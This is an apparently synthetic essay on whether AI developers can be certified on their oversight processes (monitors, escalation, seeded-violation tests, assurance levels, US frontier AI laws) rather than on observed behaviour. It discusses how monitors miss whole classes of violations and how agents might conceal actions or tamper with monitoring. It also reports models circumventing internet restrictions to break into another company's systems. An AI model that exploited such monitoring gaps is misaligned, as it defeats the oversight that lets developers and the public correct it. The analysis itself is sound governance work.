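# Certifying AI developers on their oversight processes instead of observed behaviour

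## Two things a certificate can rest on

Certification lets outsiders learn whether an AI developer meets a safety requirement without inspecting the developer themselves. An assessor checks the developer, or one of its systems, against the requirement and formally states that it complies if it does. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators can act on that statement. The assessor may base the statement on how the developer and its systems have behaved, or on the processes the developer uses to oversee itself.

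Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that writes and runs software, and an assessor offers the developer two certificates. The first is for passing a set of several hundred test tasks, during which the agent never opened a file it had no permission to open. The second is for having working ways to detect when an agent opens such a file, cut off its access and deal with whoever let it happen. A developer may qualify for only one of them, because its agent might pass every test but go unmonitored afterwards, or misbehave often despite excellent monitoring.

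Companies can already buy something close to a certificate for observed behaviour or for oversight processes. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a performance test for applications built on language models, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The test measures correctness, factual consistency and toxicity, among other things. BSI also certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. IBM holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, obtained after an audit by the certification firm Schellman, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. It covers the policies, practices and safeguards that guide the development of IBM's Granite language models. But IBM's vice-president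 for AI models spoke of certification "for our flagship Granite models", which a customer could easily take for a verdict on the models themselves.

### What the terms cover

*Conformity assessment*, a plain-language guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) define it more broadly, as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Their definition lets a developer attest to its own compliance, though they warn that this creates a conflict of interest. Both definitions need a stated requirement and someone to vouch that it has been met.

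Observed behaviour is what people have seen a system or its developer do in tests, ordinary use or recorded incidents. Developers already commission such evidence about their systems from outside organisations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives as examples METR's assessments of dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's evaluations of scheming and deception, and Irregular's tests of skill at cyberattack. Evidence about a developer's own behaviour might include that it released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, or reported a break-in three months late.

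Oversight machinery is the set of rules, monitoring, escalation routes, powers to stop work and sanctions that an organisation uses to police its own conduct and that of its AI systems. In the software-writing example, a rule forbids the agent to use any password that did not come with its task. A monitoring program reads the agent's logs and flags each attempt to break the rule. An escalation route sends the flag to a safety engineer on call, and on to a committee of the board if the engineer's manager ignores it. The engineer can also stop work by cutting off the agent's access or delaying a release, without asking the people whose bonuses depend on that work. As sanctions, the agent loses its permissions, and an employee who switched off the monitor to meet a deadline may be fired.

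The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026 promises much of this (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. The external reviewer's task is to establish whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, so the finding would be about the oversight process. The accord is voluntary and creates no government certificate. However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor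 report that on 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on an end-of-month deadline for engaging external safety auditors.

### Three ways to regulate a risk

The idea of holding a company to its internal processes is much older than AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note in *Management-Based Regulation* that any organisation plans, acts and produces results, and that a regulator can step in at each stage. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or the steps. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result and leaves the means to the firm. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan and run its own risk controls, aimed at a goal the public cares about.

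A technology rule for a meat plant, for example, might specify the oven, and a performance rule might cap the bacteria in the finished product. American inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which misses microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required plants to adopt a planning system, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the hazards at each step. It finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how and how often to check it. When a reading crosses the limit, the plant must find the cause, correct it and keep the affected food off the market. It keeps records of all this for the inspectors, but it chooses the limits and methods itself.

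HACCP, the textbook example of regulating management, also lets regulators check results as well as paperwork. The department's inspectors may take their own samples and measurements, and a plant that ships contaminated food breaks the rule regardless of its plan.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among the three depends on two conditions. If a regulator can measure results cheaply, it can regulate performance. If firms resemble one another and their technology stays stable, it can work out a good design once and prescribe it to everyone. The case for regulating management is strongest when neither condition holds, because the firm then knows far more than the regulator about its own risks and how to reduce them. Even then, they call the benefits potential, since the regulator still has to get firms to take the public goal seriously in their plans and carry those plans out. In *Using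 Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call a government in this position a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to check whether they do so adequately.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue in effect that neither condition holds for AI. They point out that rules generalise, and so depend on a fairly stable class of things that cause trouble for reasons the regulator understands. AI is a collection of technologies with different designs and training data. People use them for an enormous range of purposes, and developers keep changing them. A fixed design rule can fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans racial variables from a model, for example, the model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes. They think rules about results do little better, because the harmful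 outputs may be too many to list, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

They would instead have the law require firms to document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it after release and keep revising the plan. The title compares this to a leash, which works only while someone holds it, unlike a guardrail, which needs nobody once it is up. One of their cases is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is a guess about a single accident, but it shows how they expect a review of the plan to find a gap before it causes harm.

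Coglianese and his co-author also accept other regulatory tools. Regulators can test an AI-assisted brake like any other brake, and they might dictate how a chatbot responds to someone who asks about self-harm. The two expect some firms to "go through the motions", and conclude that somebody must audit them. They cite studies in which management rules reduced pollution and food poisoning, but add that good results are never guaranteed. In an earlier work, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash were more skeptical of the approach, judging its results unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to make it the main form of environmental protection.

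The 2025 argument covers all of AI, from film recommendations to cancer screening, while certificates for frontier developers concern a handful of companies that build broadly similar general-purpose models. For these companies, the argument from variety has to rely more on the many uses of each model and the speed of change than on differences between firms. The 2025 argument also concerns what the law should require companies to do, which is a separate question from whether an assessor who finds that a company does those things may vouch for its safety.

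### Developers, systems and the evidence about them

In 2021, Cihon and colleagues gave an early statement of the choice between certifying products and certifying processes. They reviewed seven programmes and proposals covering AI systems, individual people and organisations. Several looked at how a developer worked, but none certified the development process itself. Cihon and colleagues saw this as a gap because some qualities of a product are hard or impossible for outsiders to observe. What economists call credence attributes, such as bias, show up only over many observations. Potemkin attributes, such as whether the developer tested the product rigorously before release, never show from outside, so only someone with inside information can vouch for them.

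They also distinguish two ways a certificate can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate misdescribes what it certifies, as when a company proclaims ethical principles, wins a seal for them and does not enforce them. In means-ends decoupling, the company honestly meets every criterion, but the criteria do nothing to advance the scheme's goal. They pointed to early work at ISO on a management standard for AI as a possible way to fill the gap. ISO published that standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023.

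The subject of a certificate does not determine the kind of evidence it rests on. Malta's scheme, which Cihon and colleagues describe, certifies a particular AI system for a particular use, but the application covers development and maintenance processes, corporate governance and the name of a responsible administrator. BSI's October launch likewise included a certificate for how well a company manages the risks of one product.

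| | Evidence from observed behaviour | Evidence from oversight machinery |
|---|---|---|
| About a system | BSI's performance test for language-model applications | Malta's scheme; BSI's product risk certificate |
| About a developer | A review of its incidents and broken promises | IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |

There are good reasons to certify the developer as well as the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They class governance and safety culture among the things that change more slowly and suit periodic deep assessment. A model can also do harm inside the company before customers use it, and tests of public products would miss that. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in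 which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from one part examined in isolation, such as a component tested on its own. An assessor who studied only committees and reporting lines would run the same risk.

For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want both kinds of evidence. Their auditors would have access to model internals and training processes, as well as governance records and staff interviews. They propose four assurance levels. An audit at the lowest level mainly assesses the properties of a particular system, while audits at higher levels cover the company's systems, processes and risks and rely less on the company's own statements. Their proposal adds evidence about processes to evidence about behaviour, whereas substitution, a bolder step, would base the certificate on oversight processes instead of behaviour.

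The two overlap a little in practice. An assessor checking whether a monitor works will probably read its logs, which record what the agents did. But the assessor reads them to find out whether the monitor caught the violations, and a certificate issued on that basis does not cover how many violations there were or how serious they were.

### The argument for substitution

Substitution has practical attractions. Audits of processes may find flaws before anyone gets hurt, an advantage that the libertarian think tank behind Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees in the White House accord. A duty to have effective controls may also age better than a specification of how to build a model, as National Law Review suggests. Neither point shows that a certificate on machinery can do the work of one on behaviour. For that, one has to piece together an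 argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can observe the behaviour of a developer and its AI systems well enough to certify on it.
2. Better oversight machinery goes with better conduct.
3. An outside assessor can judge the machinery and will report truthfully on it.
4. The machinery keeps binding its owner when compliance is costly.

If all four hold, an assessor may certify a developer on its oversight machinery alone.

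The motive for certifying developers on their oversight processes is the premise that outsiders cannot observe behaviour easily and completely. If they could, it would be better to certify on behaviour. But the premise gives no reason to trust the oversight processes, and someone who accepted that alone might sensibly refuse to certify any developer.

A certificate for oversight processes would be informative only if those processes are linked to developers' conduct. The link has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, companies with good processes tend to be the careful ones, which is enough to help a customer choose between developers. In the strong version, the processes themselves improve conduct. A government that orders every developer to adopt them needs the strong version to be true, because careless companies will then have them too.

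The premise about the assessor is that they are both skilled and honest. Cihon and colleagues want qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than simply accept the applicant's documents. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications, testing methods or independence standards for the auditors, whom the companies may choose and pay themselves.

The last premise concerns what a developer does when following its procedure would lose it money. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to make a plan and then whether to carry it out. Let *M* be the firm's net payoff from carrying out the plan, which may be negative, and let *P*₂ be the penalty it expects for having a plan and ignoring it. By the second decision the firm has already paid for planning, so it carries out the plan only if *M* is greater than −*P*₂. Suppose that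 holding back a dangerous model would cost a developer $50 million and that the expected penalty for releasing it against the company's own rules is $10 million. A developer that considers only money releases the model. A separate penalty for having no plan would get the plan written but would not change this decision. Massachusetts has a similar law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans to use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but does not require them to follow the plans. A certificate on oversight processes is worth relying on only if something keeps *P*₂ high enough, or the cost of compliance low enough, that the developer follows its procedure even when doing so loses it money.

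## Whether oversight exists, is well designed, works and is enough

Someone who calls a developer's oversight process good may mean that it exists, is well designed, operates effectively or is adequate. A process is well designed if it would meet its stated aim when run properly. It operates effectively if people and software do run it that way, consistently over time. It is adequate if, working as designed, it keeps the risk acceptably low. Each of these can be true while the next is false, and an assessor needs different evidence for each.

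The developer of the software-writing agent in the earlier example has a rule against using other people's passwords, a program that monitors the agent's logs and an engineer on call. An assessor could confirm in an afternoon that all of this exists. But the oversight is poorly designed, because the program reads only the logs of the product that customers use, while the company's own staff work with a more powerful version that nobody monitors.

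The developer then extends the monitor to every copy of the agent and sets a target for an engineer to review each flag within fifteen minutes and cut off the agent if the flag is genuine. Anyone who reads the procedure would expect it to meet the target. The design is now sound, but the process doesn't work because nobody has signed up for weekend shifts, so a flag raised on Friday night waits until Monday.

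Next the developer hires weekend staff, and for six months the engineers meet the response-time target every time. But an agent with somebody else's password can copy a customer database in two minutes. The process works as designed. Whether it is enough depends on what the database holds, how often agents try to copy it and how much harm the public will accept, and response times don't measure any of these.

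Assessors can easily miss this last gap because they tend to judge a process against the company's own target. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review of a developer's frontier AI framework, its written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. A compliance review establishes whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review establishes whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough for the risk. A company that promises less will find the compliance review easier to pass.

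### Design on one date, operation over a period

Accountants already distinguish a procedure's design from its operation, because investors and customers rely on company procedures they cannot inspect themselves. An internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors and fraud in a company's accounts, such as a second signature on large payments. In the US, auditors assess these controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The auditor tests a control's design by working out whether it would prevent or catch a serious misstatement if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed, and tests its operation by finding out whether such people do run it that way.

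When one company relies on another's controls, there are two types of report on them, depending on whether an auditor has tested that they work. If a manufacturer outsources its payroll, for example, its auditor needs to know about the payroll firm's controls and gets a report on them from that firm's auditor. The international standard for these reports is ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). A type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, and it must describe the auditor's tests and their results. The firm must have applied its controls consistently for the whole period, and good results last year do not justify less testing this year.

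SOC 2 reports, which American accountants write about firms that handle other people's data, apply the same split to security and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of a firm's controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. The firm again largely sets the target. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor uses the profession's criteria to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the firm met its own "service commitments and system requirements". A customer with a clean Type II report still has to decide whether the firm committed to enough.

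If AI developers had reports like these, a Type I report should reveal that the monitor reads only customers' logs. It probably wouldn't reveal that the weekend shifts are empty, because an auditor finds that by checking what happened on a few weekends.

Each claim also takes different work to check. To check that oversight exists, the assessor reads the rule and the organisation chart and asks to see the monitor running. Homewood and colleagues call high-level material like this structural. They warn that it gives little assurance that a company does what it promises, but they list a review of this material alone as the "minimalist" option.

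Auditors often use a walk-through to assess design. The PCAOB describes an auditor following one transaction from its origin until it reaches the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them at each important step. An assessor of an AI developer would follow one flag from the log line that triggered it, through the engineer's screen, to the moment the agent loses access. It is also useful to ask about more than the single case. If the engineer says that her manager can close a flag without giving a reason, the assessor has found a flaw in the design.

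To judge whether oversight works in practice, an assessor needs to examine many cases. Auditors expect to get the least evidence from asking people, more from watching them, more again from inspecting records, and the most from performing the control again themselves. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. In interviews about AI safety, employees may also hold back because they fear legal trouble or breaching a confidentiality agreement, though Homewood and colleagues note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior managers.

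The assessor samples the half-year's flags, giving every flag a chance of selection, and checks what the engineers did about each one sampled. Under Malaysian Institute of Accountants rules, an item the auditor cannot test counts as a failure, which removes the incentive to lose embarrassing records. The auditor must also investigate the nature and cause of each failure.

However carefully the assessor samples the flags, they show only what happened to violations that the monitor caught. To learn about violations it missed, the assessor has to know that a violation took place without relying on the monitor, and the simplest way is to plant one.

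### Sixty planted violations

A seeded violation is a harmless breach of the rules that an assessor plants to see whether the oversight process catches it. In the running example, the assessor has a copy of the agent open a dummy file using a password that did not come with its task.

If the assessor plants 60 violations over three months and the monitor catches 57, the observed catch rate is 95 per cent. The true rate could be rather different because the sample is small. A 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 86 to 99 per cent. Even if the monitor caught all 60, the interval would run from 94 to 100 per cent.

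Catching a violation is not the same as stopping it. Suppose the engineers cut off the agent in time in 90 per cent of the cases that the monitor catches. If *c* is the share caught and *s* the share of those stopped, then

share that gets through = 1 − *c* × *s* = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

So 14.5 per cent of violations get through, though uncertainty about the catch rate alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 23 per cent. Improving the engineers' performance could help more than improving the monitor, because perfect engineers with the same monitor would let through only 5 per cent, while a perfect monitor with the same engineers would still let through 10 per cent.

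The oversight process determines what fraction of attempted harmful violations succeed, but the number of harms also depends on how often agents attempt them. With the same oversight, 145 violations succeed if agents attempt 1,000 a year, and one or two succeed if they attempt 10. The seeding exercise cannot measure that rate, because the assessor chose how many violations to plant, in this case 60.

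A developer with worse oversight can still cause less harm if its agents attempt fewer violations. Suppose a rival's oversight lets half of all violations through, but its agents attempt only 10 a year. It causes 5 harms a year, against 145 at the company with the good monitor. An assessor who compared only their oversight would rank the company with the good monitor higher, even though it causes 29 times as many harms.

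The assessor can estimate the missing number from the monitor's catch rate. If the monitor flagged 950 genuine violations in a year and catches 95 per cent of them, agents attempted about 1,000, or between roughly 960 and 1,100 given the uncertainty in the catch rate. But this estimate uses evidence about what the agents did, which a certificate covering only oversight processes would leave out. Financial auditors' reports can omit a similar number. PCAOB's *AI 18*, an interpretation of the American rules for reports on service firms, calls for auditors to disclose the number and type of any relevant failures they find and the size of the sample, but not how many items they drew the sample from.

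### Whether planted violations resemble real ones

The whole calculation depends on the monitor responding to real violations as it does to planted ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will.

Assessors can plant only violations they have thought of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, during an internal test in 2026, OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sixty planted password breaches would have given little warning of that break-in. Planted violations must also be harmless, which may make them look different from real ones, and they are rarely as well hidden as the work of an agent trying to avoid notice. Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, and the PCAOB tells them that controls are usually more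 likely to miss fraud than honest error.

An average catch rate can also hide a type of violation that the monitor never catches. Suppose the 60 planted violations consist of 20 types with three examples of each, and the monitor catches every example of 19 types and none of the last. The catch rate is 95 per cent, but an agent that commits the missed type gets past the monitor every time. Copies of the same model may well find the same way past the monitor, so at a company running thousands of copies, violations could usually go undetected. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it is valid only if real violations come in the same mix as the planted ones. I would therefore give more weight to why the monitor missed those three violations than to the 95 per cent catch rate.

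A catch rate measured with planted violations can also be too low, because an assessor who hunts for weak spots will plant violations that are harder to catch than ordinary ones. In March 2026, a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic learned what to repair, but a catch rate from the same exercise would have been too low for everyday violations and perhaps about right for those of a cunning agent.

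Assessors can narrow the gap by modelling their test violations on real incidents and keeping the timing secret. The PCAOB already has auditors vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. An assessor could also read a random sample of logs by hand to look for real violations that the monitor missed. This works when violations are common, but if one session in 100,000 contains a violation, an assessor who reads 10,000 sessions will most likely find none, whether the monitor is good or bad.

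### Watching the overseers

Planting violations and sampling records are both ways of observing the behaviour of the overseers, who include the monitoring program, the engineer who responds to a flag and the manager who backs or overrules her. A certificate of operating effectiveness therefore also rests on observed behaviour. Without such evidence, a certificate could cover only whether oversight exists and is well designed, which is the equivalent of a Type I report.

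The argument for certifying oversight instead of behaviour starts from the premise that outsiders cannot observe the behaviour of a developer and its AI systems well enough. Outsiders may have the same trouble observing the overseers, which complicates the argument. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. They count this as a benefit of audits, and it does help safety, but it also means that engineers may answer flags faster than usual while the assessor is present.

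Overseers are easier to observe than the agents they oversee. An assessor can stage an incident and compare the overseers' response with the written procedure. An agent's work is too open-ended for any list to cover everything it might do wrong. This advantage is smaller when the monitor is itself an AI model.

Under *AS 2201*, auditors examine a company's controls together with its accounts. The PCAOB has them judge a weakness in the controls by what could go wrong, so controls can be seriously weak even in a year when the accounts are right. But if the auditor finds a serious error in the accounts that the controls would have missed, that is a sign that the controls are weak. The audit of the accounts is therefore a check on the auditor's judgement of the controls. Certifying AI developers on their oversight processes alone would lack this check.

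A finding on whether oversight works also covers only a past period. The specimen report in PCAOB guidance includes a warning that later changes may invalidate its conclusions. The same guidance does not require an auditor to report a design flaw that could cause harm only in future periods, and gives the example of a firm without an adequate disaster recovery plan. Payroll changes little from year to year, but an AI developer may replace its agent within months with one that works faster or conceals its actions better. The old test results would then show only how the monitor performed on an agent that was easier to oversee.

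### The four AI Assurance Levels

Testing whether oversight works in practice requires much deeper access than reviewing documents. Brundage and colleagues rank their four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), by how much confidence an outsider can place in the conclusion. Brundage, the lead author, has a stake in the idea. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and then founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The forecasts and very rough cost estimates below date from January 2026.

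| Level | Time and access | What the auditor may still miss | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some filters switched off, organisation chart, written statements, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
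| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
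| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

A high level is not a good mark. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

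At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice. This is enough to support a claim that oversight exists and, to some extent, that it is well designed. Claims about how oversight operates in practice need at least AAL-2, where the auditor reads release checklists and escalation logs, asks people in several departments how they really make decisions, and repeats some of the company's own tests. The auditor might then conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying.

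AAL-3 puts all of the company's activities in scope, but a reader who expects the company to exploit any opening would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for that reader, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

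Practice in 2026 moved towards AAL-2 without clearly reaching it. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in the first of what Charnock and colleagues call embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do. In the second, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or reach the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Each team worked inside the company it was assessing, but for days or weeks, whereas AAL-2 takes months.

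The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting more such assessments, Anthropic's on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues want them to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. To test the design and operation of oversight, evaluators would check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters and reliably flag harm, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. There is still debate about what would make an audit adequate. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for audit adequacy, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

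Few organisations have all the skills this work requires. Homewood and colleagues rate the four big accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and rate specialist evaluators such as METR the opposite way. An accountant can sample flags, but planting 60 convincing violations requires someone who knows how agents misbehave. Joint teams are one of the options Homewood and colleagues consider, though they create some confusion over who is responsible for the result.

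### Taking one model for the whole company

An auditor with good access can still look in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, which is the mistake of judging the whole from a part. All four also apply to findings about oversight.

They call the simplest error portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, including unfinished versions, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may find the flagship model tightly controlled and miss a riskier system. The monitor that read only customers' logs would cause this error in an audit of oversight.

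Configuration drift happens when the company changes the system around a model after the audit. The model may stay the same while engineers give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. If an audit measures a monitor's catch rate in May and engineers raise its flagging threshold in June to reduce false alarms, the measured rate no longer holds.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help to cause harm when software chains many of its actions together over a long task. Strong controls can also keep a system safe when the model inside it has worrying abilities. An oversight process can likewise fail even though each part passes its test. The monitor might flag violations within a minute, and the engineers might answer every flag that reaches them, while a fault in the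 software between the two loses one flag in five. An assessor could find that fault only by following a violation from start to finish.

The last error is boundary mismatch. A company may protect its public product well but leave its training systems or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) less protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, so a good result for oversight of the public product would not apply to that copy.

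Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware as well as its models and governance, because records of computer use may reveal a large undisclosed training run. Reliably accounting for computer use is technically difficult, and at the lower assurance levels auditors will probably have to rely on the company's own account of how it uses its computers. In that case, a monitor's high catch rate covers only the models the company has disclosed to the auditor.

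## What current laws and standards check

An AI law has to define what it covers before anyone can check compliance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models.

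Their main complaint is that training computation is a poor guide to danger. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which a threshold on training ignores. Training computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Companies could exploit these decisions to keep a model just under the threshold.

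Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulation triggered by a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. In the United States that would cover perhaps five to ten firms. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly. They also want the rules to cover a developer's procedures and activities. No test of a model would reveal, for example, how well a company guards secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by insiders.

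One objection to a spending threshold is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply and escape the rules. Spending is also a proxy, and a company could try to hide it in subsidiaries. Combining spending with other triggers can make the gaps larger if a developer must meet all of them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, reserves its heavier duties for developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It counts affiliates' money, which makes spending harder to hide in subsidiaries. But a start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would avoid those duties, as would a rich company that trained all its models below the computation threshold.

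Ball and Ramakrishnan may be right about coverage, but they take no position on what the rules should require. They think regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A regulator can learn a lot from studying a company's procedures and still be unable to vouch for its safety. Laws and standards for developers require one or more of four findings: that a process exists, that the developer follows it, that it is adequate, and that a product performs as it should.

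### Publishing a framework and following it

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures its model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents.

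SB 53 lets each developer decide what to promise under each heading. One might promise to withhold any model that crosses its threshold for help with biological weapons, while another promises only that a committee will discuss the result. The law makes both promises enforceable, although the second offers less protection.

No outside assessor has to check that the developer keeps its promises. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. A developer's public statement that it follows its framework therefore has some legal weight, although it is a self-assessment.

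New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required somebody to judge the model's risk. The governor's amendments replaced that approach with one close to California's, so the act now mainly requires a developer to publish its procedures and follow them.

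The two states were part of a wider movement. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on frontier AI, including one in Michigan, had shifted away from liability and towards transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that developers publish and implement.

These laws also give regulators some evidence about behaviour, mostly through incident reports. How much depends on what counts as an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, and finds that the draft's definition did not require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. The draft also left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which the state laws cover. The July FRONTIER Act includes such deception if it happens outside a test designed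 to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. It also includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. A regulator can learn more from the Act's definition, because near misses are more common than disasters.

### Audits of compliance

Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of a developer's compliance and internal controls. According to Tam, the audits begin in 2028.

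The July FRONTIER Act sets out a similar audit in detail. A large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would describe and explain any material deviation. The report would also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it had named senior people to implement the framework and given them enough authority to do so. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

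Such a report would resemble the accountants' Type II report more than their Type I, because it would cover what the company did as well as what it planned. The bill gives auditors access to the staff, systems and records they reasonably need. It also bars financial ties between auditor and developer, and any payment that depends on the audit's result.

However, the text leaves the depth of testing to "generally accepted" auditing practice, which barely exists for frontier AI. One auditor might plant violations to see whether the monitor catches them and another might read the alert log and interview the head of safety, yet both could sign a report of substantial compliance.

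Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. But requiring a framework to include risk thresholds does not ensure that they are set at the right level.

The fines could give a developer more reason to keep its promises. In the earlier example, a developer could lose $50 million by holding back a model. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would not change a purely financial decision to release it. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is also $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that broke its framework for more than 50 days could be fined more than the $50 million it saved. A fine that large would require someone to discover the violation and a court to impose close to the maximum.

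The external auditors in the White House accord are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, which is close to a test of operating effectiveness. But according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so the auditors may be hired before the standards exist.

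### Judging whether the safeguards are enough

In addition to the compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would require a more ambitious assessment of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to assess developers.

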